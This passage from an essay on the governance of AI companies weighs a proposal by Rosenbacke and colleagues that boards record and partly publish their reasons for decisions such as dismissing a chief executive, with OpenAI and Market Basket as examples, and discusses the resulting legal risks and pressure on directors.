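The evidence for the scheme is thin. The paper lists 50 older mechanisms, from football referees to bank supervisors, but admits that these are illustrations and don't show that the arrangements would work for AI. Three of its four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, an interest they disclose. The paper also concedes that a published record makes people answer for a decision but doesn't necessarily make them accountable, because accountability requires a possible consequence. The only consequence in the first stage is embarrassment. That stage is still easy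 enough to be worth doing, and a company's refusal even to say who could stop its chief executive would be informative to investors.

### Lawsuits and pressure

Directors who write down their reasons and publish some of them give their opponents material to use against them. A dismissed founder can search the statement for a false sentence and sue over it. Investors can claim that the directors knew of a problem for months and concealed it. Employees, reporters and politicians learn whom to pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept part of this objection. They note that a map of who holds each power also shows where to apply pressure, and that a record of a decision can reveal a weakness.

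Under one proposal, the public would learn that a record exists, who owned the decision and what happened, while the evidence and the names of internal critics would stay with the supervisor. The same division works for a dismissal, and it limits the risk of defamation because the board publishes fewer detailed charges. OpenAI's directors stayed silent, but several still had to testify in Musk's lawsuit, which also brought out Sutskever's memo, including its unchecked stories. Market Basket's directors also went to trial, where they could point to the concerns they had given Demoulas in writing, and they won. A careful record is therefore more likely to help directors in court than to hurt them, but a careless one can do serious damage.

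Silence also did not protect OpenAI's directors from pressure. Their names were public, and nearly all the staff demanded that they resign. A timetable fixed in advance might have helped them, because they could have refused to negotiate until the reviewer had reported. Directors can also ask the company to cover their legal costs, including after they leave the board.

The objection still has some force. If every dismissal exposes directors to years of lawsuits and public abuse, some good candidates will refuse to serve, and others will make whichever decision is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of surgeons who keep their death rates down by turning away the sickest patients. For the board of a fast-growing AI company, the easiest decision to defend is nearly always to keep the founder. Rules that require directors to explain a dismissal should therefore also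 require them to explain, at least to the reviewer, why they kept a chief executive after a serious written complaint.
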